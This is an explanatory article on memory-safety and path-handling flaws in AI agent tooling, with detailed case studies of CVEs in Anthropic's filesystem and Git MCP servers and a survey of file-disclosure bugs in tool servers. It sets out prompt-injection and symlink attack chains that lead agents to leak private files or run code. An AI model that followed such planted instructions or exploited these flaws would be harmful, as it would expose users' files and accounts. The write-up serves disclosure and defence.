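# Memory-safety and file-handling vulnerabilities in AI agent software

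## How these bugs arise and how untrusted data reaches them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it, for example, read files or run commands. The model only turns text, and sometimes images or video, into more text. Ordinary programs open the files, decode the pictures, fetch the web pages and pass the results back. These programs have the same kinds of bugs as other software, and an agent regularly gives them untrusted input, meaning any data that someone other than the user or operator can write.

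Two long-known kinds of bug recur in AI agent software. A memory error makes a program read or write memory that it should not. A file-handling error makes it open a file other than the one its author intended. Both appear in the *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its entries on using memory after it has been released (*CWE-416*) and on file paths that escape their intended directory (*CWE-22*) date from 2006.

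### The software around the model

An agent is built around a harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is structured model output that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the path of a file to read. Some tools are part of the harness. Others, such as tools for reading a file or staging a commit, can come from separate programs called tool servers. Agents commonly discover and call tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) found over 6,000 MCP servers in a single public directory.

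The model runs inside an inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests to it. That server may belong to a cloud provider or run on the user's own machine. The harness, the tool servers and the inference server may each contain several file parsers, which are libraries that turn a PDF, an image, a video or an archive into data a program can use. A harness written in JavaScript or Python also needs a language runtime, the program that executes its code. Any of these components may run in a sandbox, which is enforced from outside the component and restricts what it can read, write or contact.

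Bühler and colleagues trace an agent that writes documentation for a code repository, with one tool server for files and another for web pages. The request "summarise this repository" takes much the same course. Suppose that a stranger wrote the repository and that the user has just downloaded it. The stranger's bytes, or those of other strangers, then enter the software at every one of these steps:

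1. Before the request arrives, the inference server loads a model file. If that file came from a public site, whoever uploaded it chose every byte, including the fields that give the size of each part.
2. The harness starts the tool servers, collects the list of tools they offer and sends this list to the model with the request. Many coding harnesses also look in the project directory for settings and instruction files, which the repository's author controls.
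3. The model asks for a directory listing. The file names that come back are the stranger's text, and some of the entries may be links to other places on the disk.
4. The model asks for the README and some source files. The tool server works out where each requested path leads, opens the file there and returns the contents.
5. The repository contains a PDF manual and a demonstration video. A parser in the tool server, the harness or the inference server decodes them.
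6. The README refers to a web page, so the model asks the web tool to fetch it. The page's author supplies the content, and the website can also suggest a name under which to save the download.
7. The harness adds each result to the model's context, the material that the model reads before it replies, and sends everything back to the inference server. The loop continues until the model returns its summary.

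The language runtime also handles this data at most steps, because it manages the memory that holds the harness's text and buffers.

### Memory errors

Programs keep much of their working data on the heap, a region of memory that they request and release in blocks as they run. In C and C++, the languages of many parsers and inference servers, the programmer must manage these blocks. The program requests a block of a given size from the allocator, the code that hands out blocks, and stores the block's address in a variable called a pointer. When the program no longer needs the block, it releases, or "frees", it. The allocator may then give the same memory to another part of the program.

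A use-after-free is the use of a block of memory after the program has released it. An invented document parser shows the order of events:

1. Allocate. The parser requests a block for a record that describes a picture. The record includes the address of the function that will draw the picture.
2. Keep a pointer. The parser adds the block's address to a list of all the pictures on the page.
3. Free. A field in the picture turns out to be damaged. The code that handles the error releases the block but leaves its address in the list.
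4. Reuse the block. The parser requests memory for a caption of the same size. The allocator returns the block it has just got back, and the caption, which the document's author wrote, fills it.
5. Use the old pointer. The parser works through its list, reaches the old address and treats the bytes of the caption as a picture record.

After step 4, as MITRE puts it, the memory "belongs" to the code that holds the new pointer. The harm depends on what the program does in step 5. A read can disclose whatever now occupies the block, and a write can corrupt it. If the program takes a function's address from the block and jumps there, whoever wrote the document may have chosen that address. Often the program crashes. MITRE treats the weakness as the result of an earlier mistake, such as a badly handled error, two threads that interfere with each other, or confusion over which part of a program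 should free the memory. Reviewers miss such bugs partly because the line that frees the block and the line that uses it can each look correct and can sit far apart in the code.

A double free is a related mistake in which a program frees the same memory address twice. This corrupts the allocator's records. According to Cybersecurity Help's *CWE-415*, two later requests for memory may then receive the same block. Two parts of the program then use the same memory, so data that an attacker supplies to one part overwrites what the other has stored.

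An out-of-bounds access is a read or write outside the intended block of memory. MITRE's *CWE-125*, which covers out-of-bounds reads, gives the example of a program that receives a message with a stated length and copies that many bytes without checking how many arrived. If a 100-byte message has a stated length of 5,000 bytes, the program copies the message and the next 4,900 bytes in memory. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, worked this way and could expose private keys. Unlike an out-of-bounds write, an out-of-bounds read doesn't change the program's data, so a server can leak its memory and keep running normally.

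A heap-based buffer overflow, MITRE's *CWE-122*, is an out-of-bounds write past the end of a heap block. MITRE's example is a routine that rewrites text for a web page, replacing each ampersand with a five-character code while reserving only four characters of output for each character of input. An output block sized for 100 input characters holds 400, but 99 ampersands produce 495, so the last 95 overwrite neighbouring data. Heap memory commonly contains function addresses, because C++ programs use them to call objects' methods. If the overflow replaces one of these addresses, the program's next call through it goes to a location the attacker chose, so a malformed file can cause the program to run the attacker's code.

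To choose that place, an attacker has to know where things are in memory. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) places a program's memory at random addresses so that an attacker cannot predict them. MITRE classes it as an additional layer of defence and warns that real attacks often begin with a different bug that discloses an address. A seemingly minor leak can therefore give an attacker the address needed to exploit an overflow. This combination recurs in the video decoding of vLLM, a widely used inference server.

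Memory-safe languages such as Python, JavaScript, Java and Rust prevent most of these bugs, because their compiler or runtime rules out memory errors except in code marked unsafe. The protection covers only code written in those languages, so an agent whose own source has no memory errors can still depend on several programs that do. A Python tool server that opens an image may call a decoder written in C, and the Python and JavaScript runtimes themselves contain large amounts of memory-unsafe code.

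### File errors

File-handling errors need no memory corruption. MITRE describes path traversal as independent of programming language, and a program in Rust is as open to it as one in C. Suppose that a user named Ana gives a file tool access to the directory `/home/ana/project` and nothing else:

```
/home/ana/
├── private-notes.txt
├── project-old/
│   └── plan.txt
└── project/
    ├── README.md
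    ├── docs/
    │   └── guide.md
    └── latest -> ../private-notes.txt
```

In a path, the segment ".." means "one directory up". It can be harmless, since `docs/../README.md` leads to the same file as `README.md`, but it can also lead up from `project` into Ana's home directory. Path traversal (CWE-22 in MITRE's list) occurs when a file name leads a program outside the directory it was meant to stay in. The class also includes absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system. MITRE notes that Python's standard function for joining two paths discards the first if the second is absolute, so code that appears to place every file under the allowed directory may place some outside it.

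The entry `latest` is a symbolic link, which points to another path, and programs follow such links by default. A program that opens `latest` therefore gets the private notes, even though the name contains nothing suspicious. MITRE's *CWE-59* lists this separately as link following.

The usual protection is a containment check, code that decides whether a requested path is inside an allowed directory. A simple check tests whether the path begins with `/home/ana/project/`. All four paths below pass that test. The middle column gives the canonical path, the file's real location after every link and ".." is resolved.

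| Requested path | Canonical path | Inside `project`? |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/project/docs/guide.md` | `/home/ana/project/docs/guide.md` | Yes |
| `/home/ana/project/docs/../README.md` | `/home/ana/project/README.md` | Yes |
| `/home/ana/project/../private-notes.txt` | `/home/ana/private-notes.txt` | No |
| `/home/ana/project/latest` | `/home/ana/private-notes.txt` | No |

A check on the canonical path gives the right answer in all four cases, provided it compares whole directory names. If the programmer leaves off the final slash and tests only whether the path starts with `/home/ana/project`, then `/home/ana/project-old/plan.txt` also passes. Anthropic's filesystem server had this kind of mistake. Deleting ".." from the request does not replace this check. MITRE shows a filter that removes only one occurrence, and adds that a filter for one kind of separator fails on systems that accept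 another.

An attacker has to put a symbolic link where the program will find it, which in traditional link attacks often required an account on the same computer. Downloaded repositories and archives make this easier because they can contain symbolic links. The version-control program Git stores links as part of a repository, so a copy of the repository includes them. In a Zip Slip attack, an archive's file names or links cause the extracting program to write outside the destination directory. MITRE lists a case in a container management product where a link in the archive pointed to a second link in the same archive, and only the second led outside the directory. The product checked the first link and accepted it.

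Even a correct check can fail to protect a file if the file changes before the tool accesses it. This is called a check-to-use race, or TOCTOU (time of check to time of use). For example, the tool confirms that `docs/guide.md` is an ordinary file inside the project, another process replaces it with a link to the private notes, and the tool opens the link. MITRE's *CWE-367* traces one such flaw to the use of file names in both operations. The system looks up a file name again each time a program uses it, whereas a file handle, which a program receives when it opens a file, stays attached to that file. On an ordinary desktop, the attacker needs a running process that can make the swap. An agent that builds or tests a stranger's code starts such a process itself. Many link attacks need no race, because a link that arrived with the repository is already in place when the tool first checks the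 path.

### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, and a CVE number is the public identifier of a particular vulnerability in one product or a group of related products. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10 by how an attacker could reach it and what damage could follow. A high score is therefore not evidence that anyone has exploited the vulnerability.

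Most CVEs for out-of-bounds reads describe something an attacker could do rather than a known attack. Radical Notion's *CWE-125*, a page that aggregates vulnerability records, counts 10,742 of these CVEs, of which 18, or about one in 600, appear in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The true share may well be higher, because the catalogue contains only exploitation that CISA knows about.

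### What agents change

None of these bugs depends on AI, and most resemble bugs found in web servers and browsers. But MITRE lists path traversal as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning products. Its examples include a tool for managing language models that accepted an unchecked value from an untrusted model registry, and a dataset manager that used a name taken from a download when saving a file.

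In a conventional desktop program, the user chooses which file to open. In an agent, the model makes that choice, and it may have just read a stranger's README. Prompt injection is text in untrusted input that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Through it, an attacker can supply arguments to a tool that the user installed for their own use. A developer who thinks of the caller as the user's own software has little reason to treat those arguments as hostile.

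He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, give some idea of how often developers make that assumption. They searched CVE records up to February 2026, found 119 matches and kept 24 that concerned real flaws in MCP software. In 18 of the 24, a program passed client input to a file-path resolver, a command or another sensitive operation without adequate checks. Five were path traversals. The researchers attribute the pattern partly to the design of MCP, which encourages developers to expose powerful operations as callable tools. Twenty-one of the 24 flaws were rated Critical or High, but 24 public disclosures cannot establish how severe such flaws are in general.

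None of the types that He and colleagues name is a memory error, probably largely because of their search terms. Someone recording a flaw in an image decoder would have no reason to mention MCP, even if thousands of agents used the decoder, so a count of MCP vulnerabilities will tend to leave out memory errors in the underlying software.

Agents also make their calls with little human attention. In the loop that Bühler and colleagues describe, the harness keeps executing calls until the model returns an answer or the agent stops the run, for instance because it has taken too long or made too many calls. Some harnesses ask the user to approve certain actions, but approval is a weak defence against the errors above because the user sees only the requested path. Ana may reasonably approve a request to read `/home/ana/project/latest` without knowing where the link leads, or a request to open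 a video without knowing that one of its length fields is false.

The damage that a successful attack can do depends on ambient authority, the permissions a process holds because of who started it, regardless of what the task needs. Many tool servers run on the user's machine as sub-processes of the agent, and Bühler and colleagues note that they inherit the agent's operating-system privileges. Ana's file tool needs only one directory, but because the process belongs to her, the operating system will also let it open her private notes, her saved passwords and the keys she uses to log in to other machines. Unless someone has put the program in a sandbox, the only barrier is the containment check, a few lines of code inside the same program. Memory errors are worse because an attacker whose code runs inside a parser can skip the containment check and use all of the process's permissions.

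Android applications declare the permissions they need, and the system enforces them while the application runs. By contrast, MCP defines messages and roles but leaves enforcement to the host application, as Bühler and colleagues observe. They focus mainly on tool servers built or altered to do harm, but a legitimate server with a bug has the same privileges.

### Two routes to a bug

Untrusted data can reach a flaw through a parser or through the arguments of a tool call. The model plays a much larger role in the second case because it generates the arguments.

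Opening a malformed file is enough to trigger a parser bug. When the harness or a tool passes a malformed video to a vulnerable decoder, the flaw takes effect before the model writes anything about the video, so the attacker does not have to persuade the model of anything. The model may have requested the file for a sensible reason, or a program may have opened it automatically to prepare a preview or an index. An attacker who can send requests directly to an inference server can exploit such a bug without an agent.

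Many path bugs can be exploited through an agent only if the model passes an argument chosen by an attacker to a tool. For example, an attacker plants an instruction in a README, the model reads it, and the next tool call contains the attacker's path. The attack can fail if the model ignores the instruction, the harness asks for approval, or the target file is missing. An exploit may therefore work every time when sent directly to the tool server but only some of the time through an agent.

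An attacker does not always need the model to exploit these bugs. He et al. describe flaws in tool servers as "directly exploitable without any LLM involvement", because an attacker who controls a client can supply the arguments without going through the model. This matters most for tool servers that accept connections over a network. If a server talks only to its own harness on the same machine, an outside attacker usually reaches it through the model.

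Symbolic links and archives fall between the two, and neither requires the model to obey hostile text. A link in the repository does require the model to make a call, but an ordinary one is enough. The model asks to read `latest`, as it might in any project, and the file system follows the link to its target. A Zip Slip archive already contains the dangerous file names, so a request to unpack it is enough.

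The distinction affects which protections can help. Training a model to resist prompt injection lowers the odds of an attack that depends on a planted instruction. The training has no effect on a decoder that miscounts the bytes in a video, and very little on a link that turns a normal request into a harmful one.

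## Anthropic's filesystem server: two containment checks that failed

Anthropic published the filesystem server as a reference implementation of MCP, an example that shows developers how a tool server can work. It gives an agent access to files on the user's machine, and many people install it as a finished product. The automated security researcher Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, put its downloads at about 2.8 million a month. Until July 2025, two mistakes in its containment check let an agent read and write files outside the directories the user had chosen.

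### The allowed directories

The server's tools read, write, edit, move and search for files, and create and list directories. The user names one or more allowed directories when starting the server. A harness can also send its own list, which replaces the user's, through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) feature called Roots. The 28 July 2026 version of the MCP specification deprecated Roots. The server's documentation, reproduced in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, states that the server "will only allow operations within directories specified" in one of these two ways.

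In the usual installation, only the server's own code enforces that restriction, because the process has all of the user's permissions. The documentation also describes a stricter option, running the server in a container, a sandbox that holds only its own files and the directories the user attaches. A faulty check there would expose those files and directories, but not the rest of the disk.

Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found both mistakes in a single function, which checks each requested path before a tool uses it. In simplified form, the function did this:

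```
path = the requested path, made absolute, with every ".." removed
if path does not begin with an allowed directory: refuse

try:
    real = the canonical path of path
    if real does not begin with an allowed directory: raise "access denied"
    use real
if any error occurred:
    parent = the canonical path of the directory that contains path
    if parent does not begin with an allowed directory: refuse
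    use path
```

The function removed ".." before it tested anything, so it blocked the simplest kind of path traversal. Its two flaws were in the steps described by the words "begin with" and "any error".

### The prefix flaw, CVE-2025-53110

The server used JavaScript's `startsWith` to check whether a path began with an allowed directory. This function compares two strings character by character and ignores where a directory name ends. Suppose Ana, from the earlier example, has allowed `/home/ana/project`. The second column below shows the result of the server's test, and the third shows the result with a slash added to the end of the allowed string.

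| Requested path | Begins with `/home/ana/project`? | Begins with `/home/ana/project/`? |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/project/README.md` | Yes | Yes |
| `/home/ana/project-old/plan.txt` | Yes | No |

The slash forces the directory name to end where the allowed name ends, so `project-old` no longer matches. The allowed directory itself then needs a separate equality test, because `/home/ana/project` does not begin with `/home/ana/project/`.

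The flaw exposed only files and directories next to the allowed directory whose names started with its full name, so Ana's `private-notes.txt` was safe from it. But people often name copies and backups after the original, and a directory called `project-backup` may well hold old passwords or settings. In Beber's demonstration, the allowed directory was `allow_dir`, and Claude listed and read a neighbouring directory called `allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. Resolving the canonical path gave no protection, because the server applied the same string comparison to the result.

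The current server checks whether a path begins with the directory name plus a separator. This has caused a different problem on Windows. In the discussion of Christian-Sidak's proposed fix, *Fix isPathWithinAllowedDirectories for UNC paths on Windows*, another contributor points out that the stored name of a network directory can already end in a separator. Adding a second one produces a string that no normal path begins with, so the server refuses files that it should allow, though it doesn't expose anything.

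### The link flaw, CVE-2025-53109

The server did check symbolic links, and it reached the correct answer before discarding it. Ana's project contains the link `latest`, which points to `private-notes.txt` outside the project. A request to read it went as follows:

1. The path `/home/ana/project/latest` began with the allowed directory, so it passed the first test.
2. The server asked the operating system for the canonical path and received `/home/ana/private-notes.txt`.
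3. That path lay outside the allowed directory, so the server raised an "access denied" error.
4. The error handler caught this error, as it caught every error from that block of code, and the request continued.
5. The handler tested the directory that contained the link. This was `/home/ana/project`, so the test passed and the handler returned the original path.
6. The tool opened `latest`, and the operating system followed the link to the private notes.

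A comment in the code explains that the handler is for creating new files. When an agent creates a file, the file has no canonical path yet, so the operating system reports an error. Testing the parent directory instead is reasonable, but the programmer mistakenly let the handler treat files that are off limits the same way as files that don't exist.

The handler contained a second handler that also caught refusals. When the parent directory was forbidden, this inner handler replaced the refusal with a message that the directory did not exist. The only harm was the misleading message, because the inner handler always refused access.

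Beber combined the two flaws by placing his link in a neighbouring directory that the prefix test wrongly accepted. A link inside the allowed directory also worked, so fixing only the prefix test would not have fixed the link flaw.

Ending the request on an "access denied" error and checking the parent directory only when a file is missing would still leave a gap, because a link can point to a file that does not exist yet. The operating system then reports a missing file, the parent directory passes the check, and a write through the link creates the file outside the allowed directory.

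The server now writes files in a way that handles this case. According to *Security Report*, a GitHub issue that a user filed against a different file server, Anthropic's server now creates new files in a mode that fails if the name already exists, even as a link. In other cases, it writes to a temporary file and renames that file into place, which replaces a link instead of following it. Eve also found that the server now checks the canonical path of every entry as it goes through a directory tree.

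The server takes these precautions only when writing, so a process that swapped a file between the check and the read could in principle still bypass the check. Having the kernel resolve the path and enforce the boundary in one operation would prevent this.

### How a file write can run code

Reading outside the allowed directory discloses data, but writing there can give an attacker control of the account. Operating systems automatically run some programs specified in ordinary files, for example at login or at set times, so anyone who can write to those files can choose what runs.

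On macOS, configuration files called Launch Agents name programs to start when a user logs in. Beber had Claude write one of these files through a link, and the Calculator application, standing in for an attacker's program, opened at the next login. Cymulate also mentions scheduled jobs and the settings that control which libraries a program loads as possible targets. The server's normal write function puts the file in place and macOS starts the program, so the attack involves no memory error.

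The attacker's program would run with the permissions of the user who logs in. Cymulate also warns of a complete takeover of the machine, but this requires the server to run with administrator rights. Its demonstration of reading `/etc/sudoers`, the file that determines who may act as administrator, also required those rights, since ordinary users normally cannot read that file. Cymulate says AI workflows often run with elevated privileges but gives no figures.

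### What an attacker needed

The attacker had to influence the arguments of the agent's tool calls. In Beber's demonstration of the link flaw, the attacker was a low-privileged user on the same Mac who could also type prompts into a more privileged user's Claude session. The attacker created the neighbouring directory and the link by hand. The server would not have created that directory because its parent was outside the allowed list. None of the server's documented tools creates links.

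Few people share a Claude session with a hostile colleague. A stranger's repository is a more likely source of trouble, and what it must contain depends on the flaw:

- To use the prefix flaw, the attacker plants an instruction that leads the model to request a path in a neighbouring directory. The attacker has to know or guess the name of that directory.
- To read a file through the link flaw, the attacker includes a link in the repository, and the model only has to open it in the course of ordinary work. The attacker must also know where the target file is. The contents go to the model, so the attacker gains nothing until a further tool call sends them elsewhere.
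- To run code through the link flaw, the attacker needs a link to a suitable place and control over the text that the agent writes there. This will usually take a successful prompt injection.

A deceptive link can also get past the user's approval, and the model was not a dependable check. In Beber's tests, Claude compared the directory it had just opened with the server's list of allowed directories and flagged the mismatch as a possible security vulnerability, but only after the server had granted access.

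### Disclosure, fixes and severity

Beber reported both flaws to Anthropic on 30 March 2025, the day he found them. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released the repaired version on 1 July, 93 days after the report. The CVE records followed on 2 July.

The records recommend upgrading to version 0.6.4, which follows an older numbering scheme, or 2025.7.01, which follows a newer one based on dates. *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (dsp-ant, 2025), the maintainers' advisory on the prefix flaw, lists 0.6.3 as patched but still recommends 0.6.4. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) names only 2025.7.1, the same release as 2025.7.01. According to every notice, 2025.7.01 is safe.

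Sources disagree on the severity of the link flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists it at 7.3, the same score that INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists for the prefix flaw. Beber agreed on the prefix flaw but gave the link flaw 8.4, in a post that the vulnerability tracker Intruder reproduces. His ranking fits the mechanisms better, because a link can point to any file on the disk, while the prefix flaw reaches only neighbouring directories with similar names.

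Under CVSS 3.1, an older version of the scale, GitLab scores the prefix flaw 9.6 and Tenable's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) scores the link flaw 9.1. GitLab assumes that a user has to take some part in the attack, while Tenable assumes that no user does. Either assumption can fit an agent, which may make the harmful call with or without a user watching. The CVE records list the loss of confidentiality and integrity as damage to other systems and list none in the server itself, which is odd for a flaw that exposes files on the same machine.

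No attack using either flaw has become public. CISA recorded no known exploitation of the link flaw, according to GCVE, or of the prefix flaw, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-53110*. CISA's entry for the link flaw dates from 2 July 2025, the day the CVE record appeared, so it reveals little about what happened later. GCVE also gives an October 2026 estimate from EPSS, a statistical model, of about a 0.8% chance that someone would try to exploit the link flaw within 30 days. An attack on a server that runs on one person's laptop would leave few traces for others to collect, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that no attack took place.

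The same prefix error turned up within weeks in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025), published that August, describes a version that compared prefixes instead of canonical paths and so allowed access to files outside its working directory. Developers of new tool servers no longer have to write this comparison themselves. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documents a function in the official MCP toolkit for Python that joins a requested path to a base directory and raises an error if the result resolves outside it.

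## Anthropic's Git server and a survey of 21,097 tool servers

Anthropic also published a reference tool server for Git, `mcp-server-git`. Four of its flaws received CVE numbers between December 2025 and February 2026. The Git server lacked the necessary checks, whereas Anthropic's filesystem server had containment checks that were defective.

A Git repository is a directory with a hidden subdirectory, `.git`, where Git keeps the project's history and settings. Staging a file copies its current contents into `.git`, and the next commit records them as part of a new version. A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions.

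### Four missing checks

The user can start the server with an option that names one repository, and each tool call includes a path that selects the repository to work on. The server never compared the two, according to *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, a report by Cyata, a security company that found three of the four flaws. This flaw, CVE-2025-68145, let an agent work on any repository that the user's account could reach. Cyata labels it a bypass of path validation, and He and colleagues attribute it to an incomplete check, but the code that Cyata printed contains no such check. The repaired server resolves both paths, following links, and confirms that the requested one is inside the configured one, according to *CVE-2025-68145*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database.

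One of the server's tools could create a new repository at any path (CVE-2025-68143). The other tools worked only on existing repositories, so they couldn't reach most of the disk. An attacker could use the creation tool to turn a private directory, such as the one that holds a user's login keys, into a repository and then use the other tools on it. Anthropic removed the creation tool because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68143*, the server is meant only for existing repositories.

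The third flaw, CVE-2025-68144, is an argument injection, in which a program treats data as one of its own options. The diff tool takes the name of a version to compare against and passes it to Git's command-line program, which treats an argument that starts with a dash as an option. One of these options sends the output to a file, so an attacker who controlled the argument could overwrite any file that the user could write to. Cyata observes that the diff is usually empty, so the attack effectively erases the file. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) adds that the tool for switching versions passed on its arguments in the same way. The repaired tools reject arguments that start with a dash and use Git to check that the argument names a real version.

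He and colleagues describe this flaw as shell injection, which would let an attacker run commands directly. NVD's narrower description fits the code better. The server passed the value to Git as a single separate argument, and the direct damage was to files.

The staging tool had the fourth flaw, CVE-2026-27735. It takes a repository and a list of files, but it didn't check that the files were inside the repository. It used GitPython, a Python library for working with Git, whose staging function didn't check this for relative paths either. According to OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026), the repaired tool instead calls Git's command-line program, which rejects files outside the repository. He and colleagues advise developers to replace shell commands with library calls, which is sensible protection against injection, but in this case the library lacked a check that the command-line program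 had.

### How staging and a diff disclose a private file

Suppose that Ana's `project` directory is a Git repository and that her private notes are one level above it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, a preprint from October 2026, trace how two calls to the unrepaired server return such a file:

1. The first call asks the server to stage a file, and the path leads up out of `project` to the notes. GitPython reads the notes and stores their contents in the repository. The server replies only that it has staged the file.
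2. The second call asks for the staged changes in `project` and names no file. Git compares the staged contents with the last commit, which doesn't include the notes, and so lists every line of them as newly added. The server returns this text to the model.

The first call stages a private file without returning any of its text, so a filter that searches replies for secrets would find nothing at that point. The second call returns the text but reads only what the repository already holds, so a containment check would correctly accept the path to `project`. The server has to stop the attack at the first call, by checking the path of the file to be staged. A user who approves each call may not notice that path, because staging is one of a coding agent's most routine actions.

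The notes could also leave Ana's machine through Git. OSV's advisory warns that a later commit and push could send the staged file to a remote server.

Creating a repository led to the same result. Once an attacker has turned the directory containing Ana's login keys into a repository, the attacker can stage and show the keys without leaving that repository. Huang and colleagues point out that checking the path against the newly selected repository would therefore miss the violation. The server has to compare the path with the workspace the user originally chose.

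### Running code with two servers

Cyata also found a way to run code, but it required a second tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server. Cyata first considered hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at set moments, such as just before a commit. Git ignores a hook unless the file is marked as executable, and neither the filesystem server nor the file-writing tools in AI code editors set that mark. The researchers then found that a repository's settings can name a command for Git to run on files as it stages them, and that this command doesn't need an executable mark.

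The Git server created a repository in a directory where the filesystem server was allowed to write. The filesystem server then wrote the new repository's settings, and an ordinary staging call ran the command specified in those settings. This required no flaw in the filesystem server, which wrote only where the user had permitted it to, so testing that server alone would have found nothing wrong.

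Cyata says the Git server's flaws work "on any configuration out of the box", which applies to reading and overwriting files but not to running code. To run code, an attacker also needed a tool that could write files and a prompt injection that got the model to make several tool calls. Cyata reports that most AI code editors had at least one suitable way to write files at the time, and that some of these have since become more restricted.

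Removing the creation tool blocks the first step of this attack but does not by itself prevent a file tool from changing an existing repository's settings. Cyata therefore advises users to update and to review which tool servers they run together.

### Disclosure, fixes and credit

Cyata sent its first report on 24 June 2025, covering the ignored repository setting and the creation tool. The report was marked "informative" the next day, meaning Anthropic had not accepted it as a vulnerability. Cyata sent a second report on 6 July, covering the argument injection and code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. The three CVE records appeared on 17 December, 176 days after the first report. Wider coverage followed in January, when The Hacker News (2026) named Cyata's Yarden Porat as the researcher. The record for the staging flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-27735*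 (2026), is dated 25 February 2026.

| CVE | Mistake | Fixed in | Reported by | CVSS 4.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Created repositories in any directory | 2025.9.25 | Yarden Porat | 6.5 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Let Git read data as an option | 2025.12.18 | Yarden Porat | 6.3 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Ignored the configured repository | 2025.12.18 | Yarden Porat | 6.4 |
| CVE-2026-27735 | Staged files from outside the repository | 2026.1.14 | 0dd-g | 6.4 |

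Only version 2026.1.14 and later contain all four fixes. NVD's entries for the second and third flaws list 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, and one includes the words "when it is released". OSV's list of releases skips that version and has 2025.12.18 next. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68144* and *CVE-2025-68145*, which reproduce later copies of the advisories, also give 2025.12.18.

OSV's *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* credits Porat with disclosing the repository-creation flaw and a contributor called 0dd with the fix. Huang and colleagues identify 0dd as a co-author. The advisory on the staging flaw credits 0dd-g, apparently the same person, with both the report and the fix. The preprint's abstract attributes both CVEs to the researchers' own disclosures, but its case study credits Porat with reporting the repository-creation flaw.

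All four scores are in the Medium band. He et al. nevertheless rate the three flaws from 2025 as Critical. The Hacker News gives the repository-creation flaw 8.8 on an older version of the scale, which is High rather than Critical. With the Medium scores, 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities in their dataset would be Critical or High, instead of 21.

### What "filesystem capability laundering" means

Huang and colleagues treat the Git flaws as examples of a wider class, which they call filesystem capability laundering. Users approve calls to a tool based on its contract, which is its name, its description and the arguments it accepts. An attacker "launders" the server's ambient authority by using it through a tool whose contract suggests much narrower authority.

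The formal definition compares two sets of effects. An effect is a pair made up of a file and an action, either "read" or "write". For a tool *t*, let E(*t*, *a*) be the effects of calling it with arguments *a*, and let A(*t*) be all the arguments that an attacker can bring about through content the agent reads. The attacker's reach is everything that any of those arguments can touch:

```
Reach(t) = the union of E(t, a) over all a in A(t)
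```

The second set, B(*t*; *d*), contains the effects that the tool's contract justifies in a particular deployment *d*. The deployment includes the server's version, its launch settings, the workspace that the user chose and the files on the disk. The tool launders filesystem capability when

```
Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d)
```

that is, when at least one effect within the attacker's reach is not among the justified ones. For the staging tool in Ana's repository, B contains reads and writes inside `project`, plus whatever the server needs in order to run. Reach also contains the pair (`private-notes.txt`, read), which is enough to meet the condition. A tool that Ana installed to open any file on her disk could read the same notes without laundering anything, because its B would include them.

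To demonstrate a disclosure, the researchers look for arguments that make a call read a file outside B and return its contents word for word. For a stated sequence of calls, they combine the effects and replies of all the calls. Staging a file and then running a diff therefore counts as a disclosure, even though the first call returns no contents and the second reads no file outside B.

It is hard to determine which files a tool was meant to access because MCP has no field in which the tool states the files it needs, so someone has to infer the boundary. Huang and colleagues consider launch settings, documented workspace directories and existing containment checks strong evidence of what a developer intended, and a tool's name weak evidence. For example, a tool called `read_build_log` may have been meant to read one directory of logs or any log on the machine. Huang and colleagues propose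 adding such a field to MCP so that a harness could show the requested files to the user and enforce the limit.

### From 21,097 listings to 150 cases

The researchers built a system called MCP-FSD to search for such tools among servers that run on the user's own machine. Its numbers fall sharply from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings in nine public registries | 21,097 |
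| Open-source listings | 17,919 |
| Local open-source servers selected for a trial start | 7,222 |
| Servers triaged, meaning sorted by function and file access | 4,806 |
| Servers for which the code analysis returned results | 4,292 |
| Servers with at least one suspected flaw | 2,818 |
| Confirmed instances | 150 |

The last row counts instances, a different unit from the other rows. An instance is one tool tested against one inferred boundary, so one server can have several. Dividing 150 by 2,818 or 21,097 would not give the share of vulnerable servers.

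During triage, a language model sorted the servers into twelve functional categories. Of the 4,806 servers, 787 (16.4%) could handle files even though the model had not placed them in the file-system category. Huang and colleagues use this only as a rough signal, since servers in other categories can have good reason to write files, for example to store an agent's notes.

A language model then looked in each server's code for tool arguments that reach a file operation without an adequate check. It produced 10,304 findings in the 2,818 flagged servers. To be selected for testing, a candidate had to belong to a callable tool, accept something that looks like a path, be likely to return file contents, and run locally.

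For each candidate, MCP-FSD inferred a boundary from the launch settings, the tool's description and arguments, and the code. It planted a file with a fake credential outside the boundary and a harmless file inside it. Another model-driven step tried different arguments until one reached the credential or the attempts ran out. A confirmed instance then had to pass three cases:

1. Without a sandbox, the malicious call returns the fake credential.
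2. Inside a sandbox that enforces the inferred boundary, a normal call on the harmless file still works.
3. Inside the same sandbox, the malicious call from the first case no longer returns the credential.

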